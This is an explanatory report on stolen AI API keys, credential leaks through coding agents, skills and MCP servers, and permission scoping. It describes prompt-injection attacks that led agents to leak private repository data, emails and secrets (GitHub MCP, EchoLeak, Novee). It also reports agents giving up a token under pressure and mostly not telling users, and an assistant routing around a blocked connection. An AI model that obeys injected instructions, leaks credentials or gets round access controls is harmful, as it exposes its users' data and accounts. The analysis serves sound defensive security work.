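OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent and runs an online service called Console. Console stores a team's API keys and uses them to send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so team members can use the models without seeing the keys. On 17 October 2026 OpenCode announced that intruders had entered Console the night before, through an old system that it was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console's users,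 all of whom had connected an outside model provider. The coding agent was unaffected, because OpenCode never receives the keys that people use with it.

Some users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought the thieves had, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore its customers' lost credits.

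OpenCode connected the breach to "a large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. It has legitimate uses, but the large developers forbid customers from using it to build rival models. CommandCode, also on Wiz's list of platforms, gave the same explanation for its own incident.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to calling the theft of API keys "distillation". Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* quotes him as saying it was unclear why the volume was so high and what it had to do with training models. Semana's *Hackeo a una herramienta de IA habría generado cobros* notes that nobody has published conclusive evidence of how distillation was connected to the intrusion.

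OpenCode's explanation is plausible. Distillation requires many answers. In TechInformed's *google disrupts gemini model extraction attempts*, Google describes one attempt that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning, and Techzine reports that some later campaigns against Google's models used over 100 million. A developer who sent that many prompts from its own account would have to pay for them and might be banned. Stolen keys would spread the prompts over hundreds of customers' accounts and hide the developer's identity. They would also give access to a developer in a country where the American companies don't offer their models.

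But resale would produce the same charges and high volume. The content of the requests would help distinguish resale from the collection of training data. Someone collecting training data would probably send long series of similar tasks, while a reseller's customers would ask about whatever they were working on. Even the content might not be conclusive, because a reseller could save its customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Wiz says demand for distillation may encourage key theft. It mentions that American companies have accused Chinese AI developers of distillation, but it has not linked those developers to these incidents. Since OpenCode has not explained how it reached its conclusion, ordinary resale seems at least as likely.

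OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad said attackers had been trying continuously for 48 hours to get into the company's systems. His team used AI models to analyse the suspicious code, but some models began to refuse because the code triggered their safety filters. OpenCode later got access to an OpenAI programme that gives verified users models less likely to refuse such work.

### Unreleased models

An API key belonging to an AI developer's employee can give access to models that customers cannot buy. In 2025 a member of xAI's technical staff left an API key in public code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the models included unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and some that seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX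 and Tesla.

GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty programme, and the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Deleting the code did not by itself disable the key, which anyone could have copied during the previous two months.

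Nobody has reported misuse of the leaked key. An intruder could have asked the models about the companies' internal work, and a model trained on private documents sometimes repeats parts of them. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who made the leak public, said the models might reveal details of xAI's development work. GitGuardian's marketing chief warned that an attacker could alter a model or plant code in xAI's software. The published findings show only that the key allowed someone to send requests to the models, and that kind of access would not normally let an attacker change the models or the software.

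Access to hidden reasoning would be especially useful for distillation, because a rival could train its model on the reasoning steps as well as the answers. The campaign Google described tried to extract this reasoning through prompts, but a key of the kind METR classes as sensitive would provide it directly. METR's warning that the May attackers may have wanted access to the most advanced models therefore matters more than the value of the credits it lost in March.

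### Weaker safeguards and the victim's name

Model providers block customers who repeatedly ask for help with crimes. Stolen access gives a blocked customer an account in someone else's name, and if the provider blocks that one too, a reseller can supply another. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that some underground services advertised as independent AI models secretly ran on commercial APIs. Their customers may have believed they were using a model built for crime.

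A stolen key can also let an attacker bypass protections that sit outside the model. A company's customer service chatbot may filter what users ask and what the model answers, but someone with the chatbot's API key can bypass those filters by sending requests straight to the model. Some business customers have the provider's permission to use weaker filters, for instance to study harmful content, and whoever steals their key gets the weaker filters too.

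A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used keys leaked by Microsoft customers to take over those customers' access to OpenAI's models on Azure, according to NHIMG's *llmjacking turns exposed nhi secrets into rapid ai abuse*. Microsoft said the group bypassed the safeguards and resold the access, and that people used it to make nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's legal action against the group became public in January 2025.

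The provider logs requests made with stolen access under the victim's account. If it detects an attempt to write malware, it may suspend the account, which stops the victim's own products from working. If someone uses the access to attack a third company, investigators may contact the victim first. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, argues in World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起* that securing this access also protects others from large numbers of cheap automated attacks.

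Some groups avoid leaving records with a model provider. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, is suspected of running open-weight models on servers it had broken into, where no provider could see its prompts. The victim pays for the computing power, and any attack the models carry out from those servers comes from the victim's internet addresses.

A victim of LLMjacking can defend itself with detailed logs, which record what each request contained. Amazon's standard records show which model someone used, but not what they asked. Even with complete logs, the victim usually sees only the address of the reseller's gateway, so it can show that the requests came from outside the company but not who wrote them.

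## How LLM applications and agents leak the credentials they hold

People who resell stolen model access need a steady supply of working keys. Thieves can get some of these keys without breaking into anything, because applications built on language models tend to copy them into places the keys' owners wouldn't think to check.

### One key's route through an agent

Suppose the engineer in the invented company wants her coding agent to look up support tickets. She installs an agent skill, a package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent, and puts the ticket system's API key in a configuration file. When she asks about a ticket, the agent runs the skill's script on her laptop, and the script receives the key as an environment variable. The script then prints its settings, including the key, because the skill's author added a line to do this when he had trouble logging in to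 the ticket system and never removed it.

In an ordinary program, the key would appear on the engineer's screen and probably go no further. But the software that runs an agent shows the model what its tools did by adding whatever the script prints to the context, the text that the model reads before each step. The model runs on its provider's servers, so the key leaves the laptop. The agent usually sends the key again at every later step, because it resends the conversation.

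The provider may record these requests, and so may any model gateway that relays them. The coding agent may also save a transcript on the laptop. If the company lets the provider train on its conversations, the key could end up in training data.

| Where the key is | Who can read it there | Why deleting the configuration file doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Any program that runs with the engineer's rights, and anyone who gets a backup | The laptop usually holds other copies |
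| The script's process | The script and every package it loads | The process received its own copy when it started |
| Printed output | Anyone who can see the terminal or its logs | The log is a separate file |
| The model's context | Anyone who can question the agent, and any tool to which the agent passes the text | The key stays in the conversation |
| Provider's or gateway's logs | Staff with access to the logs, and intruders | The engineer doesn't control them |
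| Saved transcripts | Malware on the laptop, and anyone with whom she shares the transcript | She may not know that they contain the key |
| Training data | Whoever has the dataset, and possibly users of a model that memorised the key | Changing the file doesn't change the dataset or the model |

She can make every copy useless by revoking the key, but first she has to know that it leaked.

A machine can hold many copies of a secret before an agent is involved. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build runners. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tool caches. The worm did not search the folders where agents keep their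 memory, so the number of copies is probably higher.

### Keys in public code and web archives

Developers also leak credentials when they publish a configuration file with the rest of a project. In public GitHub repositories, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys directly into these files.

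GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in new public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The total includes keys for models and for supporting services such as search. Some of the increase probably comes from better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year. The number of public commits also grew by 43%.

Coding assistants may have contributed too. Across 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits were also larger for much of the year, which gave each one more chances to include a secret. By December, their leak rate had fallen to about the rate for human-written commits.

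Developers often delete a leaked key from their code without revoking it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

Archives can preserve such keys after the original page has gone. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Leon's company, Truffle Security, scanned 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages and tried to log in with each suspected secret. The 11,908 that worked were spread over 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

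Truffle Security couldn't realistically explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, so it asked the services that had issued the most keys to revoke them, and they revoked several thousand. Despite the title, Leon searched the archive rather than DeepSeek's own selection from it. He worried mainly that models would learn from such pages to write keys into code, and he didn't test whether any model could reproduce a key.

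### Credentials in 17,022 agent skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common leak in skills is a forgotten line of code that prints a credential, as in the ticket example. The researchers recorded all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of them.

A keyword search cut the sample roughly in half. The researchers then looked for instructions that mentioned sending or storing credentials, and for code that passed a credential to a print command, a file or a web request. This left 3,156 skills. They ran each skill with Claude Code in an isolated environment, using uniquely marked fake keys so they could trace any leak to the skill that caused it.

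Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with hostile text in the material it was processing, such as a web page that told the agent to output its API key. The researchers found something suspicious in 1,427 skills, and three researchers reviewed all of these by hand. They judged 907 harmless, for example because a skill openly sent a key to the service that needed it. They classed 437 as careless and 83 as malicious. These 520 affected skills made up 3.1% of the sample and had 1,708 separate issues.

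They sorted these issues into ten patterns:

| Pattern | Cause | What the skill does | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Carelessness | Prints or logs credentials | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Carelessness | Contains a key in its code or documentation | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Carelessness | Passes credentials in commands or web addresses | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Carelessness | Leaves credentials in temporary files or command histories | 5 |
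| Remote exploitation | Malice | Lets an attacker run commands | 176 |
| Defence evasion | Malice | Disguises harmful code | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Malice | Steals keys or tricks the user into giving them | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Malice | Sends keystrokes or other data to an attacker | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Malice | Mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Persistence | Malice | Keeps an attacker's access open | 1 |

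Printing and logging account for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that can renew it. Anyone who could question the agent afterwards could have asked it for both tokens.

Chen and colleagues say that 76.3% of the affected skills (397 of 520) can be detected only by reading the instructions and code together. One skill advertised weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. A reviewer has to know what a skill is for, because code that reads a credential and contacts a server may be normal. But a scanner that reads only code can still flag a skill as suspicious. The researchers' search of the instructions picked out only 309 skills in total, so the code alone must have led them to at least 88 of the 397.

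The study also claims that 466 of the affected skills leak credentials in normal use. This doesn't fit its own tests, in which 237 of the careless skills behaved normally until the researchers added hostile text.

Of the 107 skills that contained hardcoded credentials, 72% had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials, but they don't give a comparable figure for skills without them.

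After the researchers reported all 520 skills, SkillsMP removed the 83 malicious ones. The study reports that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of the 107, but it says elsewhere that they removed the credentials from all 107 repositories. More than 50 forks (independent copies) of these repositories still contained the credentials. The study doesn't report how many developers removed the lines that printed credentials.

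### The code of 10,655 MCP servers

An MCP server can leak a credential to the model by including it in a result or an error message. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the code of 10,655 servers from GitHub and public directories and searched it for this and other leaks, without running the servers.

The tool first converts code in five programming languages into databases it can search the same way. It looks for sensitive values, such as passwords and email addresses, and discards lookalikes such as "tokens_used", which counts pieces of text. It then traces whether each value can reach a log, an outgoing web request or the server's answer to the model. It flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%.

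Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and found 8 false alarms. If the same 4% error rate applies to the rest, about 1,264 servers have a real problem. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but they describe checking only flagged servers, which couldn't have revealed any.

Most of these leaks go to logs or the screen rather than to the model. The tool found 1,110 servers that wrote credentials there in plain text, and 628 that did the same with personal data. (Many servers had more than one problem.) At most 53 servers, or 0.5% of the total, let sensitive data reach a web request or a tool's answer. Even that may overstate the problem, because one of the study's examples is a server that puts its Brave search key in the header of its web requests, which is how such keys are normally used. The figures are therefore better evidence of careless logging than of keys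 reaching model providers, though plain-text logs are still useful to an infostealer.

### Accidents, requests and hidden instructions

In the ticket example, nobody was trying to get the key. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a similar accident that the security company NordLayer observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system.

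The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

Coding agents may commonly send secrets to their model providers. Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects and recorded what the agents sent. When he asked them to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The test was small, and the request made the agents likely to open configuration files.

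An agent may also reveal a key because someone asks for it, as one of METR's agents did. AE Studio tested this with nine coding agents that had to repair a faulty pricing service and were told in writing to keep a token secret. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the solution was on a forum with 24 other agents, where newcomers had to hand over the token and run a setup script. In 181 trials, agents gave up the token 15% of the time, compared with 2% on ordinary forums.

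GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in its 50 trials, while some cheaper models often leaked the token. Only 8 of the 43 agents that leaked it told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. A company could therefore ask its agents after each task whether they had disclosed a credential, although agents may not answer as truthfully outside this test.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The model receives its task and that material as text in the same context, and may follow instructions in either. The attacker only needs a way to place text where the agent will read it, not access to the agent itself.

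Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated this kind of leak on AI developers' own code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). He submitted a proposed code change with what looked like a bug report in its description. The agent that handled such reports took commands from the description, got them approved and posted the output in the public discussion. Anthropic's system revealed secrets this way. Meged argues that each decision seemed reasonable on its own, because the command looked safe and the system published output by default.

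Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid Meged a bounty, and he then found another way to get secrets out. This went on for several rounds, and he says each fix showed him where to look next. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server or leaving log entries. This is his own account of a security test, and Help Net Security doesn't report that criminals used the method.

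People can easily miss malicious instructions hidden in files that AI agents read. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests with 500 README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. Researchers added a step that sent local files to an outside server. When they worded it as a direct command, the attack succeeded about 84% of the time. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the documents, and none identified the malicious step.

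Attackers have started to put prompt injections on real websites. The security company Forcepoint found ten examples in April 2026, including a page with an instruction for agents to send "the secret API key". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* does not mention any agent that obeyed that instruction.

### Keeping the key in a proxy

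Chen and colleagues recommend filtering recognisable keys out of printed output before it reaches the model. This would prevent many accidental leaks, but it is safer not to give the agent the key, because an ordinary password has no recognisable format and an attacker can have the agent encode a key so that the filter misses it.

With a credential proxy, the engineer's configuration file holds only a placeholder. The skill's script sends its request to the proxy, which runs on another machine or under a separate account that the agent can't read. The proxy checks that the request comes from her agent and is going to the ticket system. It then replaces the placeholder with the real key, forwards the request and returns the response. The script may still print the placeholder, and the placeholder may end up in transcripts or training data, but it is useless to anyone who can't reach the proxy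 as her agent.

Amazon's cloud requires an extra step because programs sign each request with their secret key instead of sending the key. *AWS Security Digest 260* describes a proxy that gives the agent fake keys, checks the requests the agent signs with them, and re-signs those requests with the real credentials. The proxy also logs which cloud actions the agent requested.

The proxy must send each key only to the service it belongs to. Otherwise, hidden instructions could make an agent contact an attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the real key. The attacks on LiteLLM gateways showed that the proxy is also a valuable target, because it may hold the keys of every agent in the company.

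Even a well-built proxy doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the key through the proxy. Suppose a customer submits a support ticket with hidden instructions to collect other customers' tickets and post them in a reply, and the engineer's agent follows those instructions. Each request comes from the right agent and goes to the right service, so the proxy adds the key. The attacker never sees the key but gets the data it was protecting. If the key is for a paid language model, someone who controls the agent can also run up charges through the proxy until they lose control of the agent or reach a limit.

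The proxy also has to be the agent's only way to use a credential. In another case TechRadar describes, an employee wanted an AI assistant to read internal documentation, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block it. The employee asked whether a newly created API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. A credential proxy wouldn't have prevented this unless the company had also stopped employees from creating these tokens or blocked direct connections to the documentation.

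## Permissions that are broader than the task

The credential proxy did not stop the support-ticket attack, because the engineer's agent could read every customer's tickets even though it only had to answer one ticket.

### Excess authority

Let U be the set of actions a user may take, T the set the token permits, and N the set the task needs. If the service checks both the token and the user's rights, an assistant acting for her can take only the actions that are in both U and T. Its excess authority consists of those actions that are not in N.

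Suppose the engineer asks a coding assistant to edit one repository. When she connected the assistant, she approved a token that covers 40 repositories and her mail. She is allowed to read all 40 herself but to change only 25.

| Action | She may (U) | The token permits (T) | The assistant can (U ∩ T) | The task needs (N) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read repositories | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 39 |
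| Change repositories | 25 | 40 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Read her mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send mail as her | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

This extra access does no harm while the assistant does only what she asked, but it determines how much damage a mistake or an attacker can do. The counts are a poor measure of that damage. Her mailbox may matter more than 39 repositories, because it can contain password reset emails and an attacker can use it to send data out.

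Tokens tend to accumulate more permissions than their tasks need. When a required permission is missing, the assistant stops with an error and the engineer adds it, but nobody notices an unnecessary permission because everything still works.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its permissions for them.

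Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the user had permission to write to that file. That check is harder for a language model, which receives the engineer's request and a stranger's bug report as one text and often can't tell who is asking. A program can send a database a command and a customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", as an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

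Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions it finds in documents, and filters can catch some attacks. But the NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be completely preventable. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A company that accepts this has to limit what the model can do once an attacker has misled it.

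### Where the excess comes from

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope usually covers a type of action rather than the specific task the user wants done. For example, a scope may let an assistant edit repositories when the engineer wanted one file changed in one repository. Some services offer narrower tokens, such as Hugging Face's tokens for particular repositories.

Even a careful developer may find that no single scope is the narrowest. Suppose a program has to list the titles of a user's documents. One scope lets it read the documents in full, and another lets it read and change the titles but not open the documents. Either is enough for the task, and neither contains the other, so the developer has to decide whether unwanted reading or unwanted changes would be worse.

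*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem using the tables that Google publishes for 517 of its APIs. The tables list the scopes that authorise each operation. When an operation has several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. The study generated its tasks from the tables, so it doesn't measure how often working agents face the problem.

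Companies often give an assistant even more access than it needs when they connect it through a shared service account. The service then checks only the account's permissions, not the user's, so the assistant can do everything the account can. If the account can read the personnel files, anyone who can question the assistant may be able to read them too.

Some tools also pass the token they receive to the next tool, which can then use permissions the user meant only for the first. Permissions often remain after the task is finished. The engineer may have given her assistant access to her mail in March to find one invoice, and it will still have that access when she asks for a code change in October.

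### What MCP's rules forbid

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules for how agents get access to MCP servers. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. If an agent contacts a server over the web without a token, the server refuses access and directs the agent to where it can apply for one. The user logs in there and approves the request, and the agent receives a token for that server.

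Under the rules, the agent has to name the intended server when it requests a token, and a server has to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. A server that needs data from another service, such as the ticket system, must get a separate token from that service instead of forwarding the agent's. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons. If several services accept the same token, an intruder in one of them can use it at the others, and the logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program.

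Another rule covers a confused deputy that involves no language model. Suppose an MCP server connects many agents to the ticket system, which identifies the server by one fixed ID. After the engineer approves access once, the ticket system stores a cookie in her browser so she doesn't have to approve it again.

An attacker can now register a program with the MCP server and give the attacker's address as the place to send replies. The attacker then sends her a link. When she clicks it, the ticket system finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The MCP server then sends the attacker a code, which the attacker exchanges for a token to act as her. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a server to get her consent separately for each program that registers this way.

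These rules are much better at limiting where a token works than what it permits. The separate token for the ticket system may still give access to every ticket. An agent should request few scopes, but if the server's first refusal doesn't specify any, the agent requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but publishing every possible scope is a common mistake, according to the security guidance.

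When an agent needs another scope, it requests the new one along with all those it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. An agent that reads files in the morning and has to change one in the afternoon therefore ends the day with permission to do both.

Authorisation is also optional, as it was in the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025). Servers that an agent starts on the user's computer aren't supposed to follow the authorisation procedure. They take their credentials from the environment and normally run with the user's rights.

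### Attacks on a code assistant and an office assistant

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with several private repositories and one public repository, which held a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report) on a public repository. The researchers filed one asking for the game's author to get more recognition. Its text included instructions to look through all the author's repositories and add the findings to the game's documentation.

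The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and copied information from them into a proposed change to the public repository. Anyone could read the proposal, which included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had created the repositories for the test, so no real user lost data.

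The agent only needed to read the issues in one public repository, but it could also read the user's private repositories because the MCP server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The token's permissions allowed every request, and the MCP server's code had no flaw for GitHub to fix. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

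An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same three ingredients, although Copilot couldn't send mail by itself. Copilot answers each employee's questions using the emails and files that employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which Aim Security discovered in January 2025.

The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed the instructions in it because they seemed to address a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.

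The image would load automatically, without a click from the employee, and send its address, including the details in it, to the attacker's server. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from Copilot's answers, but the attackers wrote theirs in a less common format. Microsoft also blocked images from unknown websites, so the attackers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list.

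Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Although EchoLeak defeated the defences of a widely used product, only researchers are known to have carried it out, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

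A narrower token would have helped less here than in the GitHub case. An employee may ask Copilot about any of her messages, so it is hard to predict which ones Copilot won't need. Reddy and Gujral suggest separating outside email from internal documents in the text the model reads. Copilot would then miss relevant information in some outside messages.

### File access that MCP servers don't declare

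The program behind an agent's tool may be able to open far more files than the name and description shown to the user suggest. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for such tools among MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. They catalogued 21,097 servers from nine directories but could examine only 4,806, because the rest were unsuitable for the test or failed to start.

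A language model sorted these servers by purpose and noted which ones handled files. It found signs of file access in 787 servers (16.4%) that it hadn't classified as file tools. This is only a rough signal, because other kinds of servers can have a good reason to save files, such as helping an agent remember earlier conversations.

The researchers then searched the code for missing or faulty checks on file paths, and tested selected tools. For each one, a language model drafted a list of the folders that the tool legitimately needed. The researchers placed a fake credential outside those folders and ran the tool three times:

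- With no restrictions and a request for the fake credential, the tool had to reveal it.
- In a sandbox that blocked everything outside the permitted folders, an ordinary request had to work.
- In the same sandbox, the request for the credential had to fail.

In 144 of the 150 confirmed cases, asking for a path outside the permitted folders was enough. In the other six, the path had to be hidden in a properly formatted document or similar file.

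One of the tools they tested was in Anthropic's own server for Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The server's "add" tool records a copy of a file for the next saved version, and another tool shows what has changed. An attacker who could influence the agent could have it add the user's private SSH key, from outside the repository, and then display the changes, which would put the key in the model's context. A user who approved the "add" request would have seen a routine Git operation. Anthropic fixed this flaw and removed another tool that could turn any folder, including the one with the SSH keys, into a repository.

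The 150 cases don't show how common the problem is among MCP servers, because Huang and colleagues chose promising candidates and counted tools rather than servers. The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the language model's lists of folders were. A case counted as confirmed only if it passed both sandbox tests, so any tool that the sandbox broke would have been excluded. This weakens the evidence for their conclusion that sandboxes reliably stop these attacks without disrupting normal use.

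### Map keys that became Gemini keys

A credential can gain permissions without anyone changing it. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. Developers pasted the keys into the code of public web pages so that Google could identify which project to bill. Google later used the same type of key for Gemini, its family of language models.

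Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that when someone enabled the Gemini API in a Google Cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys could use it too. New keys were unrestricted by default. A company might have published a Maps key on a web page three years earlier. If an employee then enabled Gemini in the same project for an experiment, that key would also give access to a paid model. Anyone who copied the key from the page could run up charges and read files the company had uploaded to Gemini. Google didn't warn the key's owner.

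In the terms used above, N was still the display of a map, while T had expanded to include Gemini.

Leon and his colleagues at Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found 2,863 working keys of this kind. Their owners included banks, security companies and recruitment firms. One of Google's own keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and it also worked with Gemini.

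Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google reversed its position in early December, after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites. Google then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini.

Google began the broader fix the next year. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys of the old type on 19 June 2026, and that Google planned to stop accepting the old type entirely by September. According to a copy of Google's documentation in Tech Dev Notes (2026), the replacement is an "auth key", which acts as a particular service account and works only with Gemini by default. This separates the public identifier from the secret, as Leon had recommended.

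Truffle Security also heard from developers with large bills, including one who claimed to owe $1 million. It counts the $82,000 Gemini bill described earlier among the consequences, though it doesn't show that the stolen key was originally a public Maps key.

### What narrower permissions would have stopped

Common remedies would have had very different effects on these four cases.

| Remedy | GitHub demonstration | EchoLeak | Anthropic's Git server | Google keys |
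|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited to the task | Would have kept the private repositories out of reach | Hard to apply, since a question may concern any message | No effect, because the server opened files with the user's own rights | Would have kept a Maps key out of Gemini |
| Read access only | Would have blocked the proposed change that leaked the data | No effect, since loading an image was enough | Would have blocked the "add" tool | Little effect, since thieves could still read files |
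| User approves each action | Works if she reads the requests | No separate action to approve | Works if she notices the file's path | No user present to ask |

A company can also give the agent its own identity. The agent's actions are then logged separately from the engineer's, and an administrator can limit what the agent may do, whoever is using it. If A is the set of permissions the administrator allows, the agent should be able to do only U ∩ A ∩ T. Services must still check the user's rights, because if they check only the agent's, the agent becomes another shared service account.

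Researchers have built systems that issue a new token for each task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the token lists the permitted actions and what the agent may apply them to, and the service checks every request against this list. One version, which also ties the token to a cryptographic key, passed all eight tests that the researchers had defined in advance, including tests of a stolen token and of an action outside the task. But the researchers supplied each task's permissions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a company would work out which permissions a new task needs.

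The main objection to per-task permissions is that the access a task needs may not be clear at the start. An engineer may ask her assistant to fix a failing test, and the assistant may discover only after searching that the fault is in another repository. It then has to request more access, but an assistant that an attacker has misled will also request it, probably with a plausible reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that the software that starts the agent and issues its credentials must decide whether to grant more access, rather than the agent itself.

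*Beyond OAuth* proposes having a language model translate the user's request once into a precise description of the permitted operations. Fixed rules then check every later action against that description, so hidden instructions that the agent reads afterwards can't change it. If the translation is too broad, though, the rules will allow too much. *SkillScope* (2026) applies a related idea to agent skills by comparing what a skill's code does with what the user asked for, then rewriting the code to prevent unnecessary actions.

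Research on whether agents choose the narrowest suitable tool may make the problem look easier than it is, because it can leave out unclear cases that working agents still have to handle. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the benchmark ToolPrivBench discards cases where reviewers find the difference in privilege ambiguous.

Asking the user to approve each action handles unexpected needs, but people get tired of answering. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default at the time of the GitHub demonstration, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gives no figure, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion. Careful reading may not be enough either. In the README test described earlier, none of fifteen reviewers spotted a malicious step, though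 the test was small and the participants were reviewing documents rather than answering prompts during their own work.

The engineer would probably pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer of them. Suppose a task takes 40 actions, and 36 of them only read the repository she named. If the assistant can do those without asking, she sees four prompts instead of 40. The prompts should cover reading from a new source as well as making changes, because the agent in the GitHub demonstration collected the private data before it proposed a change. Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, suggests restricting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped the attack it demonstrated, with no need for a prompt, but it would also stop the engineer's assistant from tracing a fault into a second repository.

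For open-ended work, a company can start by excluding what the agent is very unlikely to need. The engineer's assistant could begin with read and write access to the one repository and no access to her mail. It would then need her approval before opening each additional repository. If the fault involves three others, she approves three requests, and the assistant still has no access to the remaining 36.

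## Expiry, revocation, spending limits and security standards

The engineer's assistant can now open only a few repositories, but a thief who steals its token can use that access for as long as the token works. The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until the last server stops accepting it. It ends when the credential expires, unless the owner notices the theft and revokes the credential first:

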